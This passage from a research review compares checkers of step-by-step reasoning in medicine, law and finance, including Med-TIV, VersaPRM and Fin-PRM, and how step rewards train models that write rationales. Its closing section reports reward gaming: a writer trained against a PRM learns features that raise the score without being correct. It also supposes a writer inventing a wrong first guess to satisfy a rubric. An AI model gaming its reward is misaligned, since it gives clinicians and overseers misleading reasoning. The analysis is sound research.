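Med-PRM receives its passages before it starts checking and can't retrieve more. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called Med-TIV that was trained to search while it works. It writes a piece of analysis, sends a query, reads the top three results, and repeats this as many times as needed. It searches about 24 million snippets from medical textbooks and PubMed, a database of research abstracts. It outputs a written critique and one verdict on the whole rationale, 1 for no errors and 0 for at least one, but doesn't score individual steps.

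Med-TIV learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for an attempt is

R = R_c × R_f

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the rationale's label and 0 if it doesn't. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format, 0.25 if it repeats the answer markers too often, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same rationale. If five of eight well-formatted attempts reach the right verdict, the average is 0.625, so the right ones count as +0.375 and the wrong ones as −0.625. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so the researchers filtered out such rationales.

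This reward doesn't depend on the searches or the critique, so an attempt that marks a flawed rationale as wrong for a mistaken reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this reward design may lead to poor or redundant searches.

The labels come from Med-PRM's training data, and the Med-TIV paper calls them human-annotated. But Yun and colleagues describe human annotation of only 180 steps, so the labels probably record just whether the final answer was right. If so, Med-TIV was rewarded for approving rationales that skipped a check but still reached the right answer, like the short veltracin rationale for the patient with a clearance of 62.

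Zhang and colleagues compared the two checkers using up to 32 rationales per question from Qwen2.5-7B. On MedQA, a single rationale was right 61.0% of the time and a majority vote 66.4%. Med-PRM raised accuracy to 70.0% and Med-TIV to 75.3%. With four rationales, Med-TIV reached 72.1%, more than Med-PRM reached with 32. Across four question sets, Med-TIV averaged 60.4% and Med-PRM 56.7%.

Med-TIV and Med-PRM used the same collection of texts and the same number of results per search. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but Med-PRM no longer had the guidelines and most of the 32 passages from its own set-up. The two checkers also differ in much more than how they search, since Med-TIV writes out its analysis before giving a verdict.

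A separate experiment suggests that searching contributes little. With reinforcement learning but no search, the checker raised Qwen2.5-7B to 69.6% on MedQA, and adding search raised that to 70.5%. With AlphaMed, a medical model, the scores were 76.1% without search and 77.1% with it. Each gain from search is 12 or 13 questions out of 1,273, which could be due to chance. These scores don't match the main results, so the set-up was probably different, but most of the gain still seems to come from the training rather than the evidence.

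### What a search can reveal

Exam questions may make searching look less useful than it is, because a language model's training data already covers most of what they test, but it can't include the label of a new drug. Suppose a checker wasn't trained on veltracin's label but can search for it, and the patient's clearance is 24. The table adds a third flaw, a false cutoff, to the two from the dosing example.

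| Flaw in the rationale | Search based on the written steps | Search based on the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| It puts the cutoff for a lower dose at 20 mL/min, not 30. | Finds the label, which refutes the step. | Finds the label too. |
| It gives her clearance as 62. | Finds nothing that refutes the step, since only her chart has the value. | Finds the kidney rule, but the checker still has to compare 62 with the chart. |
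| It leaves out the kidney check. | No step about the kidneys exists to search for. | Her low clearance leads to the kidney rule. |

Guidelines describe drugs and diseases, so they can refute a false rule but not a false fact about a patient.

A search on the written steps could still reveal the missing kidney check by luck. Looking up "The usual adult dose is 400 mg every 12 hours" might return a paragraph whose next sentence gives the kidney rule. The checker would then have to notice that the rule applies to this patient and that the rationale omits it.

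Med-PRM's query includes both the question and a rationale, so details of the case can retrieve a passage about something the rationale never mentions. But the step-labelling instructions don't cover omissions, so at best a check missing from the rationale would lower the score of the recommendation.

Med-TIV can also look up facts that a rationale omits, as one published example shows. A man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy, and the task is to identify how the responsible drug works. The rationale attributes the ringing to taxanes, a family of cancer drugs, and picks the wrong mechanism. Med-TIV starts from the cancer, notes that the usual treatment includes cisplatin, which the rationale never mentions, and searches for that drug's side effects. The search confirms that cisplatin can damage hearing, and Med-TIV rejects the rationale.

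The model looked up cisplatin based on the case and its training on bladder cancer. A model that had never seen veltracin's label would have no such hint about the kidneys, although it might have learned that kidney function often affects doses. The example is weak evidence about omissions because the researchers chose it to illustrate the method and the rationale's answer was wrong. Neither team tested its checker on rationales with deleted steps.

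### Starting from the case

A more systematic approach is to work out which rules apply to the patient before reading the rationale. VerClin, described in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), matches rules to patients, but it uses the results to write an answer rather than to check one.

A language model turns each guideline into logical conditions that trigger or exclude it, and turns the patient's conversation into a list of separate claims. A program then compares the two and marks each condition as entailed, contradicted, both (if the evidence conflicts) or unknown. In the researchers' invented example, a man with chest tightness has a normal heart test, but he also has a sore calf and has just taken a 13-hour flight. The normal test does not cancel the other findings, so the guidance on blood clots still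 applies.

Matching guidelines then go to the model that writes the answer, in an order set by

d = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

Each guideline gets a priority score from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and a trigger score from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak), and guidelines with lower totals come first. This puts unlikely but dangerous possibilities ahead of likely but minor ones, because a critical guideline with a weak trigger has a lower total than a low-priority one with a strong trigger.

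The difference between "contradicted" and "unknown" is especially useful for a checker. If the chart gives a clearance of 62, it contradicts the condition "clearance below 30", and the full dose is right. The condition is unknown if nobody has measured the patient's clearance. VerClin uses a guideline only if the case proves one of its triggers, so it would not use the rule about halving the dose when clearance is unknown. Catching the missing blood test would require a separate rule triggered by the prescription itself, such as "measure kidney function before giving veltracin".

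VerClin scored 50.4% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that graders score against checklists. GPT-5.2, the model that writes VerClin's answers, scored 45.7% when it simply received the five best-matching guidelines. On a set of clinicians' questions, VerClin scored 74.4% and GPT-5.2 with the guidelines scored 69.9%. The two methods tied on a third benchmark. However, the guidelines came from benchmark checklists, and Fan and colleagues refined the system using its failures on the benchmarks it was tested on. They acknowledge that the results measure performance on benchmarks the system was fitted to. VerClin also has no step that checks whether the final answer includes the guidance.

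*MedGuideX* (2026) offers a way to make that comparison. Its judge receives a guideline passage, a case and a response, and gives zero if the response recommends the right action but omits the decisive reason. The judge's instructions include "Do not supply missing reasoning on the respondent's behalf." The short veltracin rationale would therefore fail even for the patient with a clearance of 62. Each test case also has two variants, each with one fact changed, and only one of the changes alters the right action. For veltracin, the variants could be patients with clearances of 70 and 24. A model that ignores kidney function would give all three patients the same dose, which would be wrong for the patient with a clearance of 24.

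A checker could combine the two methods by using the case to find the rules that apply, then looking for each one in the rationale. The best evidence that this would help is Fox and colleagues' experiment with clinical notes, in which listing the transcript's facts first made it easier to detect which ones the notes had left out. That experiment used only facts stated in the transcript, and finding the right medical rule is harder than listing those facts.

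### When the evidence is missing, buried or in dispute

The search may not find the evidence the checker needs. Zhang and colleagues warn that their collection may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines. Med-PRM's search could also go wrong because of its query. In training, the query contained a rationale that reached the right answer, but in use it contains a random one, which may be wrong. If that rationale names taxanes as the cause, passages about taxanes could fill the limited space, and the checker would then use them to score all 64 rationales.

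Finding the right guideline isn't always enough either. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gave models either the relevant excerpt or the full guideline. For a patient with low sodium and high blood sugar, a model given the excerpt ordered an urgent brain scan. With the full guideline, most of which concerned fluid calculations, the model treated the sodium and sugar but left out the scan. Errors in applying cutoffs, contraindications and rules for particular groups of patients rose from 0.82% with the excerpt to 1.99% with the full text. These models were writing recommendations, but a checker reading a long guideline could overlook requirements in the same way.

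Converting guidelines into programs avoids the problem of long texts but depends on accurate input. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which uses guidelines from England's health advisory body, concludes that clinicians would need to make sure the system distinguishes a condition the patient doesn't have from one nobody has recorded. The system is not yet ready for direct clinical use.

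Guidelines can also be a poor standard for a particular patient. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, warns that relying on guidelines can produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate". In one of its cases, ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare both missed a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes one drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug for it. A checker that compared each prescription with the guideline for the condition it was meant to treat could miss the cascade, because every prescription might look correct.

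In another case, an answer from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, left out newer guidelines and did not mention that other sources might interpret the laboratory results differently. Suppose that one country's veltracin label sets the kidney cutoff at 30 and another's sets it at 45. A patient with a clearance of 38 would get different doses under the two labels, so the checker's verdict would depend on which label the search returned. Med-PRM's verdicts are plus or minus and Med-TIV's are 1 or 0, so neither can show that the labels disagree. The judge in *MedGuideX* has a third option, "review", for cases where the passage and the patient's details don't settle which actions are acceptable. A checker with that option could show the clinician both labels and let them choose the dose.

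## Evidence from law and finance

Researchers have also built step-level checkers for law and finance, but have mostly tested them by checking whether the final answer was right. Two legal studies from 2026 score omissions separately. One covers 22 court cases, and the other tests summaries and similar documents instead of rationales. The closest finance study is a benchmark of documents with missing figures.

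### Errors in premises and conclusions

The most detailed count of errors in legal rationales comes from *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025). Its 175 multiple-choice questions come from a study guide to US civil procedure, the rules for bringing a lawsuit. Each question included the relevant law, so the models didn't have to recall it. Student annotators read 120 rationales, 30 from each of four models.

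The annotators treated every step before the conclusion as a premise. Of the 537 premises, 132 had an error. The annotators recorded 115 misinterpretations of the law or the situation, 8 invented facts and 8 irrelevant premises.

They then labelled each conclusion as right or wrong and noted what was wrong with the reasoning behind it. The published counts add up to 118:

| | No error | False premises | Incomplete premises | Answer misquotes the option |
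|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 35 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong conclusion | – | 59 | 11 | – |

About a tenth of the rationales therefore had incomplete premises. The true share is probably higher. The definition of misinterpretation includes leaving out part of the context and applying a rule incompletely, so an unknown number of the 115 misinterpretations were omissions.

Mishra and colleagues also built an automatic evaluator from GPT-4o. It caught 87% of the faulty premises and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones, but it could not detect when a right conclusion was drawn from incomplete premises. The evaluator labels a conclusion by checking whether any premise has an error and whether the answer matches the key. These checks reveal a missing premise only when the stated premises look sound but the answer is wrong, so the evaluator would pass the short veltracin rationale for the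 patient with a clearance of 62, which reaches the right answer.

Mishra and colleagues call this kind of error very rare, and their annotators found only one. But people often overlook omissions, and one case among 48 correct conclusions is too few to estimate a rate.

The evaluator's false alarms also distort the paper's main results. On the full set of questions, GPT-4-turbo answered 72.5% correctly, but the evaluator rated only 41.7% of its rationales as both correct and free of errors, which suggests that over 40% of its right answers had flawed reasoning. Human annotators, however, found flaws in at most 3 of the 18 right answers they checked. The evaluator wrongly flagged 13% of this model's sound premises, which is enough to wrongly flag nearly half of sound rationales of typical length.

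Translating legal arguments into formal logic could expose missing premises. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from general logic in which a model skipped the rule connecting its facts to its conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. But the problem stated the rule, so a human reader could have supplied it too. A formal verifier would also reject many harmless omissions.

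### Missing steps in human rights cases

Courts answer some legal questions by following a fixed list of steps. When someone complains to the European Court of Human Rights that a state has violated their freedom of expression, the Court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess recent cases of this kind. Three senior law students recorded whether each of the four steps was present in the model's reasoning and, separately, how thorough it was compared with the Court's own reasoning.

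Without guidance, the model usually followed all four steps. The step it skipped most often was lawfulness, which was missing from about 10% of answers according to the students and 18% according to three language model judges. Each student read only 20 unguided answers, so 10% is about two of them. When the prompt described the four steps, the model almost never skipped one.

The judges agreed with the students on 96% to 98% of labels for whether a step was present. This is weak evidence that the judges can find missing steps, because nearly every step was present. A judge that always answered "present" would have matched about 98% of the labels.

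The judges' scores for the thoroughness of the steps correlated only weakly with the students' average scores (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that judges can't replace human evaluators. They may be right, but the students agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, so noise in the human ratings could explain part of the weak correlation.

A rationale can also include a step but omit the consideration that decides the case. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, so the restriction was proportionate. GPT-5.4 discussed whether the restriction was necessary but missed this practical point, and a checker that looked only for the four steps would not have caught the omission.

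Correct predictions were not a sign of good reasoning either. The model predicted the Court's decision correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, but always predicting a violation would have been correct in 77%. An answer's thoroughness had almost no correlation with whether its prediction was correct (0.08).

### Omissions planted in court documents

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark based on Korean court decisions, contains more omissions. Its builders removed legally essential content from correct summaries, lists of precedents, statements of legal issues and descriptions of evidence. Three attorneys reviewed the items. Models then had to judge each version true or false.

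Omissions were the hardest of the eight problems tested. The 13 models averaged an F1 of 0.450 on them. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the true and false items were balanced. GPT-5.4 scored 0.533 on omissions and 0.933 on hallucinations. Models did worst on lists of precedents with a relevant case removed, averaging 0.293.

In one example, a summary correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary even though it left out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

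The task may exaggerate how poorly models detect omissions. Every sentence in a shortened summary can be true, so a model asked whether the summary is true or false could reasonably accept it. The 64-token limit on answers also left little room to work through a long judgment. Better instructions could raise these scores, as they did when Park and colleagues defined omissions for their judge model.

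### Step checkers trained for law

*VersaPRM* describes a process reward model trained on 14 subjects, including law. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 84,098 rationales for multiple-choice questions. A 70-billion-parameter model, which was given the correct answers, then marked the first bad step, if any, in each rationale. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the "sound" verdicts and 70% of the "flawed" ones.

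They tested the checker on 145 other law questions from the same collection. It weighted the votes of 16 rationales per question by each rationale's weakest step:

| Checker | Law questions answered correctly | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 35.9% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | 36.3% | +0.4 |
| LlamaPRM800K | 36.9% | +1.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 37.2% | +1.3 |
| VersaPRM | 43.9% | +7.9 |

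The most informative comparison is with LlamaPRM800K, the mathematical checker that became VersaPRM after further training on the 14 subjects. This training added about seven points. Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the style of the questions, but subject matter clearly helped, since a version trained on varied subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics from the same collection.

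Law had the largest gain of any subject, at 7.9 points, but that is only 11 or 12 questions, and the system still got most law questions wrong. The researchers planted five types of error in some additional training data, but deleted steps were not among them.

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a checker on Hong Kong court cases. GPT-4 scored each step on whether it fitted the facts and the law and on whether it advanced the argument. A third score was the share of continuations from that step that reached the court's decision. The lowest score became the step's label, so a high score on one measure could not offset a low score on another. When the checker flags a step, the system identifies the type of error and tries to correct it. For a misapplied legal principle, for example, it checks whether the rationale has established each required element.

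The full system matched the court's decision in 80.3% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the same 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on judgments. It also covered 64.6% of the items in the courts' judgments, compared with 54.6% for the fine-tuned model. Coverage measures the completeness of the ruling, not of the reasons behind it. The comparison doesn't isolate the checker's contribution, because the full system had also learned from the courts' step-by-step reasoning.

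*LawThinker* (2026) describes a legal agent that verifies each step with tools. One tool compares cited statutes with an official database, and another checks whether a document has all its required parts.

### How Fin-PRM labels steps

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-PRM*, trained a checker on 3,000 rationales for Chinese financial exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales. The questions came with expert explanations, from which a language model extracted a list of financial terms and definitions. Each step then received three scores between 0 and 1:

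- **Importance:** the share of eight continuations that reached the right answer.
- **Quality:** a language model's rating of the step's logic and relevance.
- **Accuracy:** the average of two yes-or-no checks, one on whether the step validly leads towards the right answer and one on whether its facts match the expert material.

The step's overall score is a weighted average in which higher scores get more weight:

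score = Σ w_k × r_k, where w_k = exp(r_k) / Σ exp(r_j)

Here r_k is one of the three scores and w_k is its weight. A step counts as good if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a step fails both accuracy checks, but seven of eight continuations still reach the right answer and the judge rates the step's quality at 0.8. The overall score is 0.69, so the false step gets a "good" label. Under LegalReasoner's rule, which takes the lowest score, it would get zero.

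Fin-PRM also has something close to a completeness label. A whole rationale gets a positive label if

a + 1.5 × c > 1.25

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the share of the relevant financial terms that the rationale mentions. A right answer needs to mention only a little over a sixth of them. If a question has five relevant terms, mentioning one is enough. A wrong answer can also pass by mentioning more than five-sixths. And a rationale can mention a term such as "price-to-book ratio" without calculating the ratio, so this label is a weak test for omitted steps.

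Zhu and colleagues measured how the checker affected final answers. A model trained on 1,000 rationales selected by the checker scored 58.2% on the exam questions, compared with 57.1% when a mathematical PRM nine times the checker's size selected them and 43.8% when they were selected at random. The checker also beat a majority vote by 5.1 points when picking from 16 rationales.

### Errors in financial documents

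He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested error detection directly, but in documents such as research reports and contracts. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 mostly Chinese documents with 4,123 planted errors. A model has to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: flags that were right | People: errors found | People: flags that were right |
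|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. It had generated the planted errors and helped filter them, which may have made them easier for it to detect. Stronger models have since replaced it.

The 79% covers the whole general category, which includes impossible dates and repeated statements as well as missing figures, so it isn't a detection rate for omissions. A missing figure is also easier to notice than a missing consideration, because it can leave a sentence visibly incomplete.

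Audit research is beginning to address completeness. According to *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), an earlier benchmark called FinRule-Bench studies "diagnostic completeness" under explicit accounting principles. FinRCA-Bench concerns failed transactions whose relevant records are spread across several systems. Most tests of financial reasoning supply the evidence, but an auditor has to find it, so a rationale can be incomplete because nobody retrieved the right record.

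### What can be checked in each field

Legal claims have required elements, which makes some omissions easy to spot. To win a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. If a rationale says only that a driver ran a red light, a cyclist has a broken wrist, and the driver must pay, a checker with the list of elements can see that it doesn't connect the red light to the injury. Finding a missing consideration within an element, like the loose pages in the Turkish prison, takes knowledge of the case and legal judgement.

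A checker also needs to detect missing facts. *Thomson* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can identify what a legal question leaves out. One question describes a goat that has injured two farmhands but omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies.

Finance has more figures that software can recompute. Recomputing them would catch many errors, since models often set up a financial calculation well but get the numbers wrong. In *RusFinChain* (2026), a benchmark of financial problems in Russian, models' steps matched the reference solutions with an average F1 of 0.654, but only 29.4% of their final answers were right. *FinChain* (2025) also compares each step with a reference calculation. Such a score can fall because a step is missing or because one is wrong. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) classifies errors as misunderstood problems, wrong formulas, wrongly extracted numbers or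 miscalculations, and has no category for omissions.

Recomputing the figures in a rationale doesn't reveal a missing consideration. Suppose a lender approves loans only if the applicant's monthly debt payments are at most 40% of income. The rationale for approving one applicant is that she earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 towards her debts, which is 30%. Both figures match her bank statements, and the division is right. But she has also guaranteed her brother's loan, and he has stopped paying, so she now owes another $800 a month, which raises the share to 46%.

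If the lender's policy requires a check for guarantees, a checker can look for that step in the rationale, just as it would look for causation in a negligence claim. Without such a rule, the checker would have to recognize from the applicant's file that the guarantee matters.

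## Using step scores to train the model that writes the rationale

When step scores serve as rewards, the model that writes the rationales (the *writer*) learns as Med-TIV did, by comparing the rewards of several attempts at each case. Rewarding only the final dose does nothing to preserve the kidney check, because the short veltracin rationale receives the full reward whenever the patient's kidneys are healthy.

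### Rewards from a fixed list of steps

One remedy is to list the required steps in advance and reward each of them. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) does this for risk-of-bias assessment, a judgement of how far a medical study can be trusted. The paper calls its method Verifiable Process Reward Models, although fixed rules assign the rewards, not a trained checker.

Reviewers rate several kinds of bias separately. To rate a study's randomization, the writer has to answer four questions in order:

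- Does the study report how it assigned patients to groups?
- Was the method random?
- Could anyone have predicted the next assignment?
- Were the groups likely to differ at the start?

A fixed rule converts the answers into a rating. For example, an unreported method means moderate risk and a non-random one means high risk. The reward is

R = Σ (w_n × n_t + w_l × l_t) + r_final

Here n_t is the score for including the right step at position t, l_t is the score for answering it correctly, w_n and w_l are weights, and r_final is the reward for the right rating.

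Suppose a list for veltracin requires two checks: finding the patient's clearance and comparing it with 30. Each check adds 0.5 to the score if it is present and another 0.5 if it is right, and the correct dose adds 1.

| Rationale | Checks present | Checks right | Dose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, for either patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Kidney check missing, true clearance 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
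| Kidney check missing, true clearance 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False value of 62, true clearance 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rationale that leaves out the kidney check loses two points even when the dose is right, because the list assigns points to that check. An ordinary process reward model (PRM) scores only the steps that are written, and multiplying those scores can even give the rationale with the omission a higher score. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar rule for longer tasks, in which an empty result from the verifier earns no process reward.

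Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,400 assessments and tested it on 1,846 others from Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence.

| Reward in training | Ratings correct |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.9% |
| Final rating only | 81.5% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a prompted judge | 78.2% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from Med-PRM | 76.8% |
| Final rating, plus the presence of each required step | 83.1% |
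| Final rating, plus the presence and correctness of each step | 87.9% |

Most of the gain over the outcome-only reward came from checking the content of the steps. As expected, rewarding only their presence helped less, since that would give the false veltracin clearance full credit for its steps. The two learned rewards did worse than outcome-only training, although the paper's text reports that they did better. The full reward's advantage over the outcome-only reward was smaller on two other test sets, at 2.1 and 3.9 points.

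Despite their name, the rules depend partly on a language model, because they compare the writer's answers with reference answers that Llama 3.1 405B wrote after seeing the human reviewers' final rating. Two students checked 20 of these reference rationales and found 96.7% of the labels correct. The writer's prompt listed every required step, and Pronesti and colleagues don't report how often any version of the writer skipped one. The experiment therefore shows that scoring required steps improves ratings, but not how much it reduces omissions.

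A chess experiment shows more clearly what happens to the written reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to discuss several candidate moves in a fixed format, giving a likely continuation and a chance of winning for each. A chess engine could then check every claim.

| Training | Best move found | Average error in stated win rates | Chose its own highest-rated move | Engine's top moves discussed |
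|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.2% | 0.31 | 96% | 21% |
| Format, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.45 | 72% | 30% |
| Format, then outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 0.22 | 98% | 44% |

The outcome reward alone made the moves much better but most of the reasoning worse. Adding step rewards repaired the reasoning without reducing accuracy. The last column is a rough measure of omission, and the writer trained with step rewards left out fewer of the moves worth considering. Kim and colleagues found a similar decline in reasoning under outcome-only training on GSM8K, so the problem isn't limited to chess. But hospitals have no equivalent of the chess engine, which can supply the right answer to every intermediate question.

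### Rewards for asking before deciding

A model can also omit a check by never asking for the result. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, on simulated patients whose level of risk was hidden. The model could request findings one at a time before choosing an action. Its outcome-only reward was

R = U − 0.03 × number of questions

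where U is the value of the chosen action for a patient with that hidden risk. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

In the diagnostic task, the best strategy asks about 3.9 questions per case. The untrained model asked 2.5. Outcome-only training reduced this to 1.8 while raising the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, because the model learned a shortcut that worked well enough on common cases. The penalty for asking a question doesn't by itself explain the drop, since the best strategy has the same penalty and asks more than twice as many questions.

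The effect was stronger in a task about renewing prescriptions, where the checks include kidney function. After training on examples of careful questioning, the model asked 2.8 questions per case. Outcome-only training then reduced this to 1.3. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The high-risk scores come from seven patients and one training run, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

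Murphy and Saenz tried rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk:

R_train = R + λ × (total reduction in entropy)

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, and λ sets how much weight the reward gives to reducing it. In the diagnostic task, this reward raised the average score to 0.313 over three training runs, though the model still asked only 2.1 questions on average. The benefit was clearest for the 35 moderate-risk patients. The share of them with at least one of 12 attempts close to the best possible score rose from 38% to 67%. The test had only two high-risk patients, too few to show whether the reward made the model safer for them.

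The right value of λ depends on the task. In a task about dosing blood thinners, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33, and the best strategy uses about 2.8 questions.

| λ | Credit for a useful question | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.1 |

The model asked roughly the right number of questions when the credit just exceeded the 0.03 penalty per question. Even then, its average score was slightly lower than with outcome-only training, because gathering information has little effect on the score in this task.

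A reward for reducing uncertainty differs from a reward for completing required checks. Suppose 5% of patients who need veltracin have a clearance below 30. Measuring clearance reduces entropy by about 0.20, so with λ at 0.1 the credit is 0.02, less than the penalty for asking. The model would keep measuring clearance after training only if the effect on the dose made up the difference. A reward based on a list of required steps would credit the check however rarely the result is abnormal. Murphy and Saenz suggest explicit evidence requirements as a future reward, but they haven't tested one.

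### Rubrics for evidence-based medicine

Most medical questions don't come with a complete list of steps. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 15 more general yes-or-no criteria, based on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. One is whether the writer acknowledges when the passages it found don't answer its question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores each step on the criteria that apply to it, so a search gets a score for acquiring evidence but not for assessing the decision.

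The training signal for each step adds the two kinds of feedback:

A = A_outcome + 0.05 × A_step

Each term measures how far an attempt did better or worse than comparable ones. For the step term, the comparison is with other steps that the writer took after seeing similar evidence. These are the average accuracies over seven sets of medical questions:

| Training of the writer, which can search medical texts | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
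|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome reward and one rubric score per rationale | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward and rubric scores per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

A single score for the whole rationale barely helped, probably because it rewards or penalizes an early search for what the model did later. Training with step scores beat training with the outcome reward by an average of 5.8 points. When the models had first learned to imitate rationales from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, the advantage shrank to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one. Models may therefore be able to learn much of what they gain from the rubric by imitating good examples.

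The researchers also removed one stage at a time from the smaller model's reward. Removing a stage lowered its rubric score by 8 to 9 points in four cases and by 3 points for asking a clear question. This confirms that the model learns the specific behaviours that earn rewards. It doesn't show which of those behaviours improve the answers, because the researchers reported only rubric scores for this ablation.

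A rationale fails many of the criteria if it leaves something out, so the rubric does penalize some omissions. But none of the criteria mentions a particular medical check. One requires the writer to identify the features of the case that determine the answer, and the short veltracin rationale might meet it by naming the infection.

The method for refining the rubric could also hide common omissions. The researchers started with 26 criteria and dropped any that fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the sample rationales met, since such criteria barely distinguish one rationale from another. This rule would remove the criterion for any check that almost every sample rationale skipped. A medical expert edited the final version and could have restored such a criterion, but only if they noticed it was missing.

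### Selecting rationales for emergency triage

*SÛRE* (Ghebriout, Guibon and colleagues, 2026) used step scores to choose training examples instead of directly rewarding the model that writes the rationales. The data came from the emergency department of a Paris hospital, with 30,000 visits for training and 5,000 later ones for testing. The model had to predict one of four levels of urgency from the patient's history alone. These levels were defined by the care the patient received within 48 hours.

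Qwen3-8B wrote eight rationales for each patient. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the steps while seeing the true urgency level, and the researchers trained a PRM on its judgments. Among the rationales that predicted the right level, they kept the one whose weakest step scored highest, then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the rationales they kept.

The scores here measure agreement with the true levels, where 100 is perfect and larger errors count more heavily. Qwen3-8B scored 37.5 when its prompt included eight examples and 38.3 when a model that judged only outcomes selected its rationales. The SÛRE writer scored 47.4, or 54.8 when the system combined eight of its rationales per patient. The paper doesn't make clear whether the outcome-only version received the same training, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than the step scores.

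Qwen3-8B trained to output only the level, without a rationale, scored 60.9. The case for SÛRE therefore depends on the rationales being useful to clinicians. The PRM agreed with the judge on 90.6% of steps, but no clinician had validated the judge's labels.

Selecting rationales by the score of their weakest step also favours those that leave out a doubtful step, and the model that writes rationales then learns from them. Ghebriout and colleagues don't report whether their model left out more steps after this training.

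### When the writer learns what the checker likes

The main objection to all of these methods is that a writer trained against an imperfect checker will learn to produce whatever the checker scores highly, a problem called *reward gaming* or reward hacking. The writer could use confident phrases that tend to raise its score, or leave out any step that tends to lower it.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found severe gaming in mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter writer using the product of a PRM's step scores as the only reward. It then answered 31.2% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 71.1% after ordinary outcome-only training. On a set of hard problems, the PRM's scores climbed during training while accuracy barely changed. When a different PRM scored the same writer's solutions, their average fell from 0.51 to 0.03. The writer had learned to produce features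 that raised the first PRM's scores but not the second's.

The example in the paper is a wordy, neatly numbered solution that reaches the wrong answer. Neither that example nor the clinical studies show the writing model dropping steps to avoid low scores. Omitting a low-scoring step can raise a rationale's total score when that total is the product or minimum of the step scores, but nobody looked for this behavior in these experiments.

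The writer could also game FaithMed's rubric. One criterion requires it to name a tempting wrong answer, say what counts against it and switch to a better one. A writer whose first diagnosis is right fails this criterion, but it could pass by inventing a wrong first guess it never made. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the rubric without eliminating unsupported claims. The higher rubric scores are weak evidence against this, because training rewarded those same criteria. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the writer learned more than how to satisfy the rubric.

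### Using step rewards only under a condition

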